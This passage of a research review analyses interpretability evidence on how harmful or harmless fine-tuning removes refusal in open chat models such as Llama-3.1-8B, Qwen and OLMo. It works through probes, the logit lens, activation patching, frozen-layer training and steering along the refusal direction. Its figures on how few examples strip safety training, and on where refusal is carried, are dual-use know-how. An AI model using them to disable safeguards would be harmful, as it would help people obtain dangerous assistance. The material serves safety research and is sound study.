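The researchers also didn't test how later layers respond to the subspace. If the run did use ReFT, the weights of those layers were frozen, so a bypass could come only from the trained edits. LoRA changes the weights, so a bypass could arise in more ways. Lee and colleagues did test later layers in their LoRA models, and copying in the original model's full activations restored refusal. But full activations contain far more than a few refusal directions, so that result doesn't show that the subspace was what restored it.

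## Bypass: a refusal signal that survives but no longer decides the answer

Showing a bypass directly requires measuring both how strongly harmful prompts project onto the refusal direction and what later layers do with that projection. The studies that argue for bypass rely largely on other evidence, mainly the scores a model gives to words such as "Sorry" and "Sure".

### Three stages of refusal in Llama 2

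In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) divided refusal into three stages: recognising a harmful request, starting the answer with a refusal, and completing the refusal without adding harmful content. They tested each stage in Llama-2-7B-Chat after two kinds of harmful fine-tuning. One used ten harmful requests with compliant answers, and the other used ten examples that gave the model a new identity as an agent that obeys every instruction. Both raised the average harmfulness of the model's answers from nearly 1 to about 4.5, as graded by GPT-4 on a scale of 1 to 5.

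The researchers first traced refusal in the original model. They wrote 55 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless version that differed in only a few words. They then copied activations from the harmful prompt into the harmless one. Information about the harmful words reached the template tokens after the request around layer 10, and the last token of the prompt around layer 14. Later layers turned this information into a preference for "Sorry" over "Sure".

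The difference in means at the last token in each layer of the original model served as a probe for recognition in all three models. In the original model, the probe separated harmful from harmless prompts well from layer 14 to the end. Identity training barely changed this. After training on harmful examples, the probe still worked well in the middle layers, but its performance dropped sharply beyond layer 19.

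The identity-trained model therefore looks like a case of bypass, since the signal along the original direction reached the last layers and the model complied anyway. A common shift is a less likely explanation, because Leong and colleagues scored the probe with F1 as well as AUROC. F1 depends on a fixed threshold, so a large shift should have lowered it. They also infer that identity training moved activations at right angles to the harmfulness direction, because harmful and harmless prompts moved by about the same distance. That inference is weaker, since a common shift along the direction would do the same.

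More seriously, a difference in means can measure whether the model recognises harm rather than whether it refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* finds a separate direction for each. Steering along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing that judgement. Training models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the harmfulness signal. If the refusal signal had shrunk in those models, a probe for harm would not have detected the change.

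The second stage showed clearer damage. Training on harmful examples lowered the logit of "Sorry" as the first word by 10.3, and identity training lowered it by 5.1. Both also raised the logits of compliant openings such as "Here" and "To" by about 4 on average. For the third stage, Leong and colleagues started the fine-tuned models' answers with the opening of a real refusal. Even with a 50-token opening, the models gave unsafe answers about half as often as without it.

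### Reading words from the middle of the network

The logit lens is a way to see which words an activation favours before the model has finished computing. It takes the residual stream after some layer and treats it as if it were the final one:

word scores = W × norm(x)

where x is the residual stream, norm is the model's final normalisation step, and W is the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is the set of logits the model would produce if it skipped all the remaining layers. Researchers can also apply the lens to the output of a single attention or MLP block, which shows roughly how much that block adds to each word's score.

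Leong and colleagues used it in this second way. The last layer's MLP contributed most to the change in first words, mainly by promoting compliant openings rather than suppressing refusals. Attention above layer 23 also promoted compliant openings. Training on harmful examples also made the MLPs in layers 18 to 23 promote refusal words less. The probe began to fail at roughly these layers, so harmful examples seem to have weakened the refusal signal as well as overridden it.

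The lens shows when a word becomes the top prediction, which may be well after the computation that led to it. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) applied it to 17 refusals by an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. "Sorry" was not the top prediction in any of them at layer 18, but it was in all 17 by layer 23. The researchers caution that this doesn't identify where the model decides to refuse.

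### A hundred harmless examples

Guo and colleagues make the most detailed case for bypass. They argue that safety training mainly teaches a model to route harmful requests to a refusal, and that harmless fine-tuning breaks this routing near the output. They tested the released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two versions with extra refusal training, one on 256 safety examples and the other on about 10,000. The table shows the ASR after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. For two of the models, it also shows the ASR when the answer had to begin with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry".

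| Version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Before | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, refusal opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 2.4% | 75.4% | – |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 24.5% | 85.7% | 34.9% |
| 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 11.0% | 59.6% | 2.1% |

Extra refusal training gave little lasting protection. The version trained on 256 examples ended up less safe than the released model under both techniques. The result doesn't depend on imitation training, because a version that learned to refuse from pairs of preferred and rejected answers went from 0% to 67.0%.

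The internal analysis compares the version with 10,000 extra examples before and after full fine-tuning, so "original model" here means a model with unusually heavy refusal training. Some of the internal changes may reflect general damage, because the model's MMLU score fell from 63.1 to 47.2 in the same run.

Guo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the activation that produces the first word of the answer, and computed the refusal–compliance margin (the top refusal word's score minus the top compliance word's) at each layer. In the original model, the refusal score climbed through the late layers and overtook the compliance score, so the margin became positive. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still climbed, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, so the margin never became positive. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning overrides the refusal signal rather than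 erasing it.

Harmful training may do more than bypass the refusal signal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* used the lens to show that refusal words emerged in the later layers of the original Llama-3.1-8B. After harmful fine-tuning for code generation, affirmative words and pieces of code appeared there instead. A list of the top-scoring words doesn't show whether the refusal words' scores fell or other words' scores rose above them, but the harmfulness directions had also rotated considerably.

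### Why a rising refusal score can hide shrinkage

The logit lens scores a word by normalising the hidden state and projecting it onto that word's row of the unembedding matrix. The refusal direction is a different vector, and it usually comes from much earlier layers. A strong projection onto the refusal direction at layer 12 may therefore produce no visible score for "Sorry" until later layers convert it.

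A shrunken refusal signal can look similar to a bypassed one. Suppose later layers turn each unit of projection onto the refusal direction into 0.8 units of score for "Sorry", and "Sure" always ends at 5. In the original model, a projection of 10 gives "Sorry" a score of 8, and the model refuses. If fine-tuning shrinks the projection to 6, the score for "Sorry" still rises through the late layers, but only to 4.8, so the model complies. The later layers work exactly as before, but they receive a weaker signal.

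The compliance score rose in Guo and colleagues' model. A shrinking refusal signal wouldn't explain that rise unless the signal normally holds compliance words down as well as pushing refusal words up. The rise is still the strongest logit-lens evidence for bypass, and it agrees with the higher compliance scores that Zhang and colleagues found after harmless fine-tuning and with the boosted compliant openings in Llama 2.

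The absolute level of a logit also means little, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Suppose "Sorry" scores 10 and "Sure" scores 8 in the original model. If they score 10 and 12 after fine-tuning, the refusal signal would look like it had survived but been overtaken by compliance, whereas if they score 6 and 8, it would look like it had collapsed. But if all the other logits also differ by 4 between these two outcomes, the model makes identical predictions in both. Subtracting the average logit over the whole vocabulary from each logit would make the separate curves easier to interpret.

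Guo and colleagues also plot the scores only for harmful prompts. Many answers begin with "I" whether or not they are refusals, so the score of such a common opening word might climb in the late layers for any prompt. Curves for harmless prompts would show how much of the surviving refusal score depends on the prompt being harmful.

A measurement of the projection onto the refusal direction is missing. If the fine-tuned model kept nearly all of that projection at the layer where the direction works best, a bypass would be much more plausible.

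### Curvature in the last layer

Guo and colleagues also measured how sensitive refusal is to changes in each of the model's weight matrices. Their measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, λ, which they estimated from gradients on harmful prompts paired with refusals. If the weights move a small distance α in the most sensitive direction, the model's refusal behaviour changes by about

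½ × λ × α²

so a larger λ means that a change of the same size does more damage.

Full fine-tuning of the refusal model on 100 Alpaca examples raised λ by a factor of 11.2 in the output matrix of the last layer's MLP, but lowered it in the middle layers. For comparison, Guo and colleagues trained another copy of the model on science questions and then fine-tuned it on the same 100 examples. Its λ for answering science questions rose by a factor of only 1.2 in the last layer. They take these results as a sign that refusal depends on a fragile route through the last layers.

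But λ after fine-tuning measures how sensitive refusal has become to further changes, and gives little information about the changes that have already happened. The extra refusal training had earlier reduced λ about a hundredfold in most layers, so by this measure the model was very robust just before fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples removed its refusals.

The estimate also depends on how confidently the model refuses. The gradient of a word's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the word's probability, and the Fisher matrix is built from squared gradients. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the gradient grows from 0.01 to 0.5 and its square grows 2,500-fold. λ should therefore tend to fall when a model learns to refuse and rise when it stops, whatever causes the change. This may also partly explain the contrast with science questions, where accuracy fell only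 from 90.9% to 77.4%.

Lower confidence can't easily explain why λ rose in the last layer but fell in the middle ones. So the curvature result is some evidence that the last layers changed differently from the others, though it is weaker evidence than the factor of 11.2 suggests.

### Patching the first answer position

To test the role of the late layers directly, Guo and colleagues patched activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one. They replaced the residual stream after a single layer, only at the position that predicts the first word of the answer, and measured how much of the margin came back:

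effect = (patched margin − fine-tuned margin) / (original margin − fine-tuned margin)

Suppose the margin is 6 in the original model and −4 in the fine-tuned one. A patch that raises it to 1 recovers 5 of the 10 points lost, an effect of 50%, and refusal words again score higher than compliance words. A patch that raises it to −1 has an effect of 30%, but compliance words still score higher.

The effect grew with depth, and patching after the last layer restored 96.9% of the margin. In the reverse experiment, putting the fine-tuned model's final activation into the original model made the margin negative. Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the lost refusal.

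The last-layer result is close to certain by construction. Only the normalisation step and the unembedding matrix follow that layer, so a model given the original model's final activation will make nearly the same next-word prediction as the original, wherever the damage occurred. The missing 3.1% presumably reflects small changes to those two parts. Lee and colleagues use a last-layer patch as a ceiling for comparing other patches, which seems a better use of it.

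The values just before the end are more informative. After the second-to-last layer, a patched activation passes through only one fine-tuned layer. If the effect were still small at that point, the last layer would be turning a good activation into a compliant answer, which would be evidence of bypass. If the effect were already 90%, most of the damage would have to be in earlier layers. The paper plots these values without giving the numbers, but it describes the effect as becoming dominant at the final layer, which fits the first case better.

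Even a small effect in the earlier layers has another possible explanation. Attention in the later layers can still read the fine-tuned activations at every other token, including the words of the request, and these could pull the patched position back towards compliance even if the later layers were undamaged. Replacing the activations at all positions removes this problem. When Lee and colleagues did this in models trained with LoRA on harmful examples, refusal returned from a middle layer with the changes to the upper layers still in place. This counts against a pure bypass in those models.

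A component in the middle of the network can also control refusal while adding little directly to the score of any refusal word. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, studied prompts on politically sensitive topics in an unmodified Qwen3-8B. One head in layer 17 ranked only 292nd of the model's 1,152 attention heads by direct effect on the output words, but disabling it weakened the contribution of five of the six later heads that Frank tested. If fine-tuning damaged a head like this, the logit lens would show refusal words losing score mainly in the later layers. A single head may matter little for the final answer, though, since disabling this head's counterpart in Phi-4-mini left all 30 test refusals in place.

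Frank's results support the general idea that models recognise a sensitive topic first and choose a response afterwards. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reaches a similar view, partly because a Yi model recognised political content but didn't censor it. The paper describes recognition, routing and output as a framework rather than an observed circuit, and accepts that other internal arrangements could produce the same results.

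### Recovery from ten examples or a short phrase

Guo and colleagues finally argue that refusal comes back too easily for fine-tuning to have erased it. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, training on only ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% in both their Llama and Qwen models. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

This fits bypass, shrinkage and common shift equally well. In the two-dimensional example, shrinkage leaves harmful prompts at 3 and harmless ones at 0, with a threshold of 5. Lowering the threshold to 2 would restore every refusal without strengthening the signal, and the model might learn to do this from a few examples. A common shift would be just as easy to reverse.

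Recovery might not require a surviving safety mechanism. Base models can distinguish harmful from harmless requests, so ten examples might be enough to teach one to refuse most harmful prompts. A useful control would be giving the same ten examples to Llama-3.1-8B before any chat training. If its ASR also fell to nearly 0%, quick recovery would show very little about what fine-tuning had left intact.

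The recovered models might also refuse too much. Guo and colleagues tested them on MMLU and two other question-answering benchmarks, none of them designed to detect over-refusal. Scores mostly held steady, but the Llama version with 10,000 extra safety examples lost 10.6 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, after recovery from 5,000 Alpaca examples.

The refusal openings in the table are more direct evidence because they change no weights. They reduced ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other. The second model can evidently still complete a refusal once it has started one, which means that much of the damage must affect how it starts. This is consistent with a bypass just before the first word. It is also consistent with a refusal signal that has become too weak to produce that word, because "I'm sorry" makes a refusal the natural continuation whatever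 the model computed about the request.

The two models differ a good deal in how well they complete refusals. With the opening in place, the version with 10,000 extra safety examples gave unsafe answers 4% as often as before, compared with 41% for the version with 256. Leong and colleagues found a figure close to the latter, about half, in Llama 2 after harmful training. Guo and colleagues used the version with 10,000 examples for the logit lens and patching. Its heavy refusal training may have made completion unusually robust, so their account of the mechanism might not apply to the released model.

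### A signal lost between the prompt and the answer

When a model reasons before answering, there are many more tokens over which its refusal signal can disappear. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal from a reasoning model's activations and tracked the probe's score through the reasoning. In models with poor safety, the score rose, levelled off about as high as in safer models, and then fell sharply over the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning.

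The high score may partly reflect the topic, because the probe was trained on refused AdvBench requests and answered everyday ones, a dataset in which refusal and harmful content always went together. Yin and colleagues got better evidence by disabling a small set of attention heads that lowered the score, after which the attack success rate (ASR) dropped below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also made the score fall less and refusals more common.

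Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found a similar drop at the start of the reasoning. They computed refusal directions in ordinary chat models and projected activations from reasoning models of the same families onto them. The projections stayed fairly close to those of the chat models over the prompt, then fell sharply at the first generated token. In the Llama-based reasoning model, they also dropped noticeably on harmless prompts, so part of the fall may not be specific to harmful ones. The study also compares sibling models rather than one model before and after fine-tuning.

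The logit-lens results suggest that the first word is an unreliable sign of whether a model will refuse. In the last layers, "Okay" and "Alright" had almost all the probability and refusal words became less likely, both when the model went on to give a harmful answer and when it eventually refused. For these models, the refusal–compliance margin would therefore count many eventual refusals as compliance.

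Forcing the first word to be "Safety" reduced ASR on StrongREJECT from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama-based model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in a Qwen-based one. Adding the refusal direction at that one token similarly reduced ASR to 7.4% and 15.0%, respectively. The later computation evidently still responds to the direction when it is strong enough. This failure looks like a bypass when measured over the prompt, because the signal is present and the model complies. It looks more like shrinkage or a common shift at the first generated token, where the projection is low and raising it restores many of the refusals.

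## Replacing activations layer by layer to find where refusal is lost

Copying the original model's activations into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time, shows how far the original computation has to run before refusal returns. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced this kind of patching between models to examine why two fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B tracked entities in a text better than the original. Copying the outputs of one group of their attention heads into Llama-7B closed the gap. Lee and colleagues applied this method to refusal, but copied the entire residual stream at a layer.

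### Two models in lockstep

For each harmful prompt and each layer tested, the procedure has four steps:

1. Both models process the same prompt. At the chosen layer, the original model's activations replace the fine-tuned model's at every prompt token.
2. The fine-tuned model's remaining layers work on the replaced activations and choose the next token.
3. Both models receive that token, and the original model's activation for it replaces the fine-tuned model's at the same layer.
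4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the answer ends or reaches 192 tokens.

Replacing the activations at the chosen layer discards everything the fine-tuned model's lower layers computed, so the result is the same as joining the original model's lower layers to the fine-tuned model's upper layers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) builds such hybrids directly, using a technique called model stitching.

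Lee and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if its first 400 characters contain a standard refusal phrase and the text is fluent. Patching the last layer gives the ceiling, the most refusal any patch could be expected to restore. The transition depth is the shallowest tested layer at which patching brings refusal to at least half that ceiling.

Two controls check that refusal comes from the content of the copied activations. The first replaces the fine-tuned model's activations with themselves, which changes nothing. The second uses activations from the original model running on a different prompt. The table shows refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B after training on 100 harmful examples.

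| Source of the activations | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 23 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | 15–75% | 90–95% | 95–97% | 93–95% |
| Another harmful prompt | 15–47% | 47–55% | 47–57% | 90–95% |
| A harmless prompt | 5–10% | 0–7% | 0–3% | 0% |

Activations from a harmless prompt restored almost no refusal, so the patch doesn't work simply by disrupting the harmful answer. The middle row is harder to explain, because if the replacement were complete, the upper layers would receive only the other harmful request, and the model should refuse that one about as often. Differences in prompt length may have interfered with the copying.

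### Transition depths in six models

The six models come from four families, since Tulu-3-8B is built on Llama 3.1. Lee and colleagues trained each model with LoRA on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples, with three runs per setting. They left out 18 of the 90 runs because the model still refused more than 20% of harmful prompts after training. The table gives average transition depths as a fraction of the network's depth.

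| Model | Layers | Fewest examples that removed refusal | Transition at that number | Transition at 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 32 | 25 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 25 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 5 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

In every model, the transition was deeper after 100 examples than after the smallest number that removed refusal. Its average depth didn't change between 50 and 100 examples. The depths for small numbers of examples are less reliable because they include only runs that lost refusal. The sweep tested only eight layers per model, so each depth is accurate to about three layers in the smaller models and four or five in the larger ones.

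In a separate set of three Llama-3.1-8B runs, refusal returned abruptly at layer 15 each time. Replacing activations with the originals restored 0% to 5% refusal at layer 12, 77% to 91% at layer 15 and 90% to 93% at layer 18.

### What the upper layers can still do

With the original activations patched in at layer 15, these Llama models refused most harmful prompts, even though layers 16 to 31 still had their fine-tuned weights. In the two-dimensional example, the original activation restored refusal under rotation, shrinkage and common shift, but not under bypass. This is therefore evidence against a bypass in the upper half of these models. It doesn't distinguish among the other three, because the original activations undo all of them.

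The models still complied after the patch at layer 12, which repairs any damage from layers 0 to 12, so the changes in layers 13 to 31 are enough to remove refusal. Since the changes in layers 16 to 31 are not enough on their own, the changes in layers 13 to 15 must play an important part.

This could be a bypass spanning a few layers. Arditi and colleagues selected the refusal direction from layer 12 in the closely related Llama-3 8B, so much of the signal may already be present there. Alternatively, the signal may still be incomplete at layer 12 in the original model, and the later fine-tuned layers may fail to complete it. Measuring the projection at each layer from 12 to 15, with layer 12 patched, would show which explanation is right.

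Lee and colleagues found that the original model makes its last contribution to the refusal direction above the transition depth in two of four models and below it in the other two. The transition depth is therefore not simply where the original model stops adding to the refusal direction. It is also a different quantity from the layer where the selection tests find the refusal direction, and Chhabra and colleagues found that this layer can move during fine-tuning.

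Restoring refusal also can't show that only the changes in layers 13 to 15 could have removed it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying good activations into a damaged run tests whether they are sufficient for a behaviour. Copying damaged activations into a good run tests whether the good ones are necessary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against treating a successful patch as proof of a unique mechanism, since other pathways may work equally well. In these models, the changes in layers 0 to 12 might have been enough to remove refusal.

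### Holding the lower layers fixed during training

Lee and colleagues then repeated the training with the layers up to the transition held fixed. In Llama-3.1-8B, they fixed layers 0 to 17 and trained only the remaining 14 on the same 100 harmful examples. Refusal still fell to at most 1%. Patching the original activations into these models at layers 18, 21 and 24 restored almost no refusal. Refusal returned only at layer 27 or 28.

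Layers 0 to 17 kept their original weights, so the refusal signal that reached layer 18 from the prompt was unchanged. The upper layers can evidently learn to comply despite it. This is clearer evidence of a bypass than a probe or the logit lens can give, because the signal is guaranteed to be intact. Some layer between 25 and 28 might still cancel the projection on the refusal direction, in which case a measurement at layer 28 would show that it had shrunk.

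Patching the other way gave a consistent result. Copying this model's activations into the original model at layer 28, 30 or 31 lowered refusal from at least 93% to zero. Activations from a Llama model trained on harmless data, with the same LoRA rank and schedule, left refusal at 70% to 85%.

Refusal rates in the other five models also fell to 4% or less with the lower layers fixed. The table gives the transition depths as layer numbers, along with the share of answers that Llama Guard rated unsafe.

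| Model | Transition, all layers trainable | Layers held fixed | Transition, lower layers fixed | Unsafe, all layers trainable | Unsafe, lower layers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 0–17 | 27–28 | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 15 | 0–15 | 17 | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15–18 | 0–16 | 18 | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 19 | 0–20 | 22–23 | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31 | 0–31 | 35–40 | 92–98% | 65–84% |
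| Yi-1.5-9B | 36–40 | 0–39 | 43 | 87–96% | 70–86% |

Patching within the fixed layers replaces activations with identical ones, so the transition had to lie above those layers. The small moves in most of the models are therefore weak evidence by themselves. Llama's move is stronger evidence, because its transition could have appeared at layer 18 but was about ten layers higher. Fixing only layers 0 to 5 of Llama left the transition at layer 15 in all three runs, although the model could have lost its refusal anywhere above layer 5.

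The unsafe rates suggest that the intact signal still had some effect on the upper layers. Across the six models, the share of answers that contained no refusal phrase but that Llama Guard rated safe rose from 7% to 30% when activations in the lower layers were replaced. Two thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a program to steal a company's data, one Llama model repeated the request and added that this is highly illegal and unethical. Replacing activations in the same number of top layers had much less effect on the unsafe rate in most models.

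Overriding an intact signal also seems to take more training. After only five harmful examples, Llama with layers 0 to 17 fixed still refused 91% to 96% of harmful prompts, compared with 5% or less when all layers were trainable. By 25 examples, this protection had collapsed. Training may remove refusal more easily by changing the middle layers, which would explain why the transition normally appears there.

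But fine-tuning can also erode refusal without updating the middle layers. Training only the bottom four layers on 100 harmful examples lowered refusal to 32% or less in all six models, and training only the top four removed most of it in five. The sixth, OLMo-2-13B, still refused 57% to 69% of harmful prompts. The transition depth therefore shows where a particular training run damaged refusal, and a different run on the same model can damage it at other layers.

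### Why the two patching studies point to different layers

Guo and colleagues also patched a Llama-3.1-8B model but concluded that the final layer is the main cause of the lost refusal. The two studies differ in at least five ways.

| | Lee and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as released | The same model after training on about 10,000 extra safety examples |
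| Fine-tuning data | 100 harmful examples | 100 harmless examples |
| Weights trained | LoRA on the attention matrices | All |
| Activations replaced | Every prompt and answer token | Only the position that predicts the first word |
| Outcome | Refusal phrase early in the answer | Refusal–compliance margin for the first word |
| Result | Most refusal returns at layer 15 | The effect grows with depth and becomes dominant at the last layer |

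Much of the disagreement could come from differences in which outcome is measured. Suppose again that the margin is 6 in the original model and −4 in the fine-tuned one. Patches at five increasingly deep layers recover 10%, 30%, 45%, 60% and 97% of the difference, which raises the margin to −3, −1, 0.5, 2 and 5.7. The largest gain comes at the last layer, but refusal words already score higher than compliance words from the third patch onwards. Researchers measuring the margin would therefore emphasise the last layer, while those measuring refusal rates would find an abrupt transition at the third.

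Heimersheim and Nanda warn that yes-or-no measures can produce such jumps and recommend using several measures together. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that patching in GPT-2 XL made the last token of a sentence's subject look more important when the effect was measured in probabilities than in logit differences.

A patch that merely damages the model can raise the margin without restoring refusal, because it can lower the score of the model's preferred compliant word. If the patch made all words about equally likely, a margin of −4 would rise to about 0, an apparent recovery of 40%. Patching in activations from a harmless prompt, as Lee and colleagues did, would test for this.

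Measuring the whole answer differs less from measuring the first word than it seems, because an answer with a refusal phrase in its first 400 characters counts as a refusal whatever follows. This can matter after harmful training, since the models that Leong and colleagues studied often began with a refusal and then added unsafe content. Scoring the full patched answers for harmful content would show whether the original activations restore more than the refusal opening.

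The number of positions replaced probably matters too, because later layers can still read the fine-tuned activations at any position left unpatched. Laubrock provides some evidence for this from models judging whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. In the two model families with checkpoints from each training stage, copying activations at the positions after the text transferred the effect of post-training from the middle layers onwards, but copying them at the text itself did not. If refusal works similarly, replacing the activations at all the template tokens after the request might restore it from a middle layer, even where replacing only the last one doesn't.

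Differences in training could still be responsible. Harmless data gives a model no direct practice in answering harmful requests. It may instead damage refusal by making the model more compliant in general, as Zhang and colleagues concluded, and that could happen close to the output. Full fine-tuning can also change the MLPs, which LoRA on the attention matrices does not change. Heavy extra safety training may also have altered where the model originally computed refusal.

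The existing results don't separate the effect of the fine-tuning data from the effect of the technique. Lee and colleagues also removed refusal with full fine-tuning on harmful examples, with or without layers 0 to 17 fixed, but they measured transition depths only in their LoRA models. Guo and colleagues also used LoRA on 100 harmless examples, but their model with extra safety training kept most of its refusals, so there is little loss of refusal to trace.

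### An experiment that would decide between the explanations

The easiest test would use the two kinds of fine-tuned model that already exist. In each, researchers would replace activations at each layer, once at only the last prompt position and once at all positions, and record both the margin and the refusal rate. If replacing all positions restored refusal from about layer 15 in the model trained on harmless data too, the disagreement would come mainly from the patching method. If refusal returned only in the last few layers, full fine-tuning on harmless data would have produced a late bypass, like the one in Llama with its lower layers frozen.

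In the second case, researchers could identify the cause by training four versions of the released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using harmful or harmless data with either LoRA or full fine-tuning. All four should lose about the same amount of refusal, so the harmless LoRA run would need thousands of examples instead of 100. The researchers would then measure transition depth by replacing activations at all positions. If the depth depended on the data and not the technique, harmful and harmless examples would damage refusal in different places. If it depended on the technique, the late bypass would come from full fine-tuning. If all four versions had a transition near layer 15, the extra safety training would be the most likely cause, and the researchers could test this by repeating the harmless full fine-tuning run on a model with that training.

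## Adding the original direction back while the model runs

Activation addition changes the fine-tuned model's activations only along the refusal direction. This makes it a narrower test than patching in the original model's full activations, which repairs everything that differs at the patched layer and so can't show how much of the repair comes from the refusal direction. Activation addition has restored refusal in some fine-tuned models, but it has often made them refuse harmless requests too.

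### The procedure

Researchers first find the refusal direction u in the original model, using the difference in means and the selection tests. They then run the fine-tuned model and change each activation x at the chosen layers and tokens:

x → x + αu

where α is the dose. Finally, they score the answers to harmful and harmless prompts, and repeat the run at other doses.

The result can depend on the choice of layers and tokens. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) added a harm-detection direction at layer 10 of a multilingual model. This raised the log-probability of a refusal word by 1.7 at that layer, but the effect faded within about two layers and was gone by layer 18. The same direction did produce refusals when its effect could build up over the tokens of the answer. An experimenter who looked only at the first word would have wrongly concluded that the later layers did not use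 it.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how an added refusal direction takes effect in three intact chat models. They added the direction at every prompt token and every generated token. About a tenth of the connections between the models' components were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect.

Attention determines how much the model reads from each earlier token and what it reads. The added direction worked mainly through the MLPs and by changing what attention reads. When the researchers held the amount read from each token at its ordinary value, steering lost only about 9% of its performance.

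So activation addition probably bypasses much of the processing a model normally uses to find the harmful words in a request. If fine-tuning damaged that processing, adding the direction could bring back refusals without repairing it.

### A sweep over layers and doses

Lee and colleagues added the original refusal direction across bands of neighbouring layers in their fine-tuned models, testing four strengths and two methods of adding it. The best setting on Llama-3.1-8B brought refusal of harmful prompts to 37%, compared with 92% in the original model. One setting on Qwen2.5-14B brought it to 98%, compared with 99% in the original, but the model also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, none of which the original had refused.

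The Llama result is hard to explain with a change along the refusal direction alone. Adding enough of the original direction should compensate for rotation, shrinkage or common shift, and the patching results are evidence against a bypass in the upper layers.

It seems more likely that Llama had also lost refusal signal along other directions, that damaged layers just above the band cancelled the addition, or that the text broke down before the dose was large enough. Four doses could have missed a narrow useful range, but a pure common shift should have been easy to repair because its useful range is as wide as the original gap between harmful and harmless prompts.

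A rough calculation can test whether a smaller dose could have avoided Qwen's over-refusal. It assumes that the refusal scores of harmful and harmless prompts are normally distributed with equal spread, and that the dose moves both by the same amount. A 98% refusal rate puts the average harmful prompt 2.05 standard deviations above the refusal threshold, and a 66% rate puts the average harmless prompt 0.41 above it, so the two averages are 1.64 standard deviations apart. In the original model they would be about 4.7 apart, if the true refusal rate for harmless prompts was 1% rather than the observed zero.

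Changing the dose doesn't change that distance, so lowering the dose until the model refused only 5% of harmless prompts would leave it refusing about half of the harmful ones. The estimate is imprecise because 98% is so close to 100% (a rate of 99% would give a distance of 1.9). Still, it suggests that no fixed dose at those layers would have restored the original behaviour, which is evidence against a pure common shift in Qwen too.

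### Restoring a different amount for each prompt

A fixed dose pushes every prompt equally, although fine-tuning may have taken more from some than from others. Running the original model alongside the fine-tuned one makes it possible to give each activation back the projection it used to have:

x′ → x′ + (u · x − u · x′) u

where x is the original model's activation and x′ the fine-tuned model's. In the two-dimensional example of shrinkage, this adds 7 to the harmful prompts and nothing to the harmless ones, so the model refuses exactly what it refused before.

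Lee and colleagues ran a test of this kind, but with a different direction. For 40 harmful prompts, they subtracted the fine-tuned model's activations at a layer from the original model's. They then used singular value decomposition to find the direction that accounts for the largest share of these differences. They restored only the part of each difference along that direction, only the rest, or the whole difference. The table shows the refusal rate in each case.

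| Fine-tuned model | Layer | Everything restored | Largest component only | All but the largest component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA on attention and MLPs, five epochs | 18 of 32 | 90% | 35% | 28% |
| | 26 of 32 | 95% | 3% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA on attention, three epochs | 22 of 32 | 93% | 0% | 10% |
| | 26 of 32 | 95% | 0% | 7% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 85% | 17% | 3% |
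| OLMo-2-13B | 17 of 40 | 93% | 82% | 5% |
| | 22 of 40 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

In OLMo-2-13B, a single direction accounted for 89% of the full effect at layer 17 and all of it at layer 22. In Llama and Yi, a single direction accounted for between 0% and 39%. The lost signal therefore seems to lie along a single direction only in some models. Labunets found that refusals in a smaller OLMo-2 model's training data have similar openings, which may be part of the reason.

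Depth could also explain some of the contrast, because the OLMo layers in the table are shallower than most of the others. But the share is 100% at layer 22 of 40 in OLMo and 39% at layer 18 of 32 in Llama, the closest match in depth, so depth is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

In the Llama model with LoRA on attention only, neither part did much alone, but together they restored more than 90% of refusals. A threshold can produce this. If each part adds 3 to the refusal score and the model refuses above 5, it refuses only when both are added. So if the largest component restores few refusals alone, that doesn't show it is irrelevant to refusal.

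The largest component also may not be the refusal direction. It comes from comparing two models only on harmful prompts, and it is the direction along which their activations differ most, whether or not that difference affects refusal.

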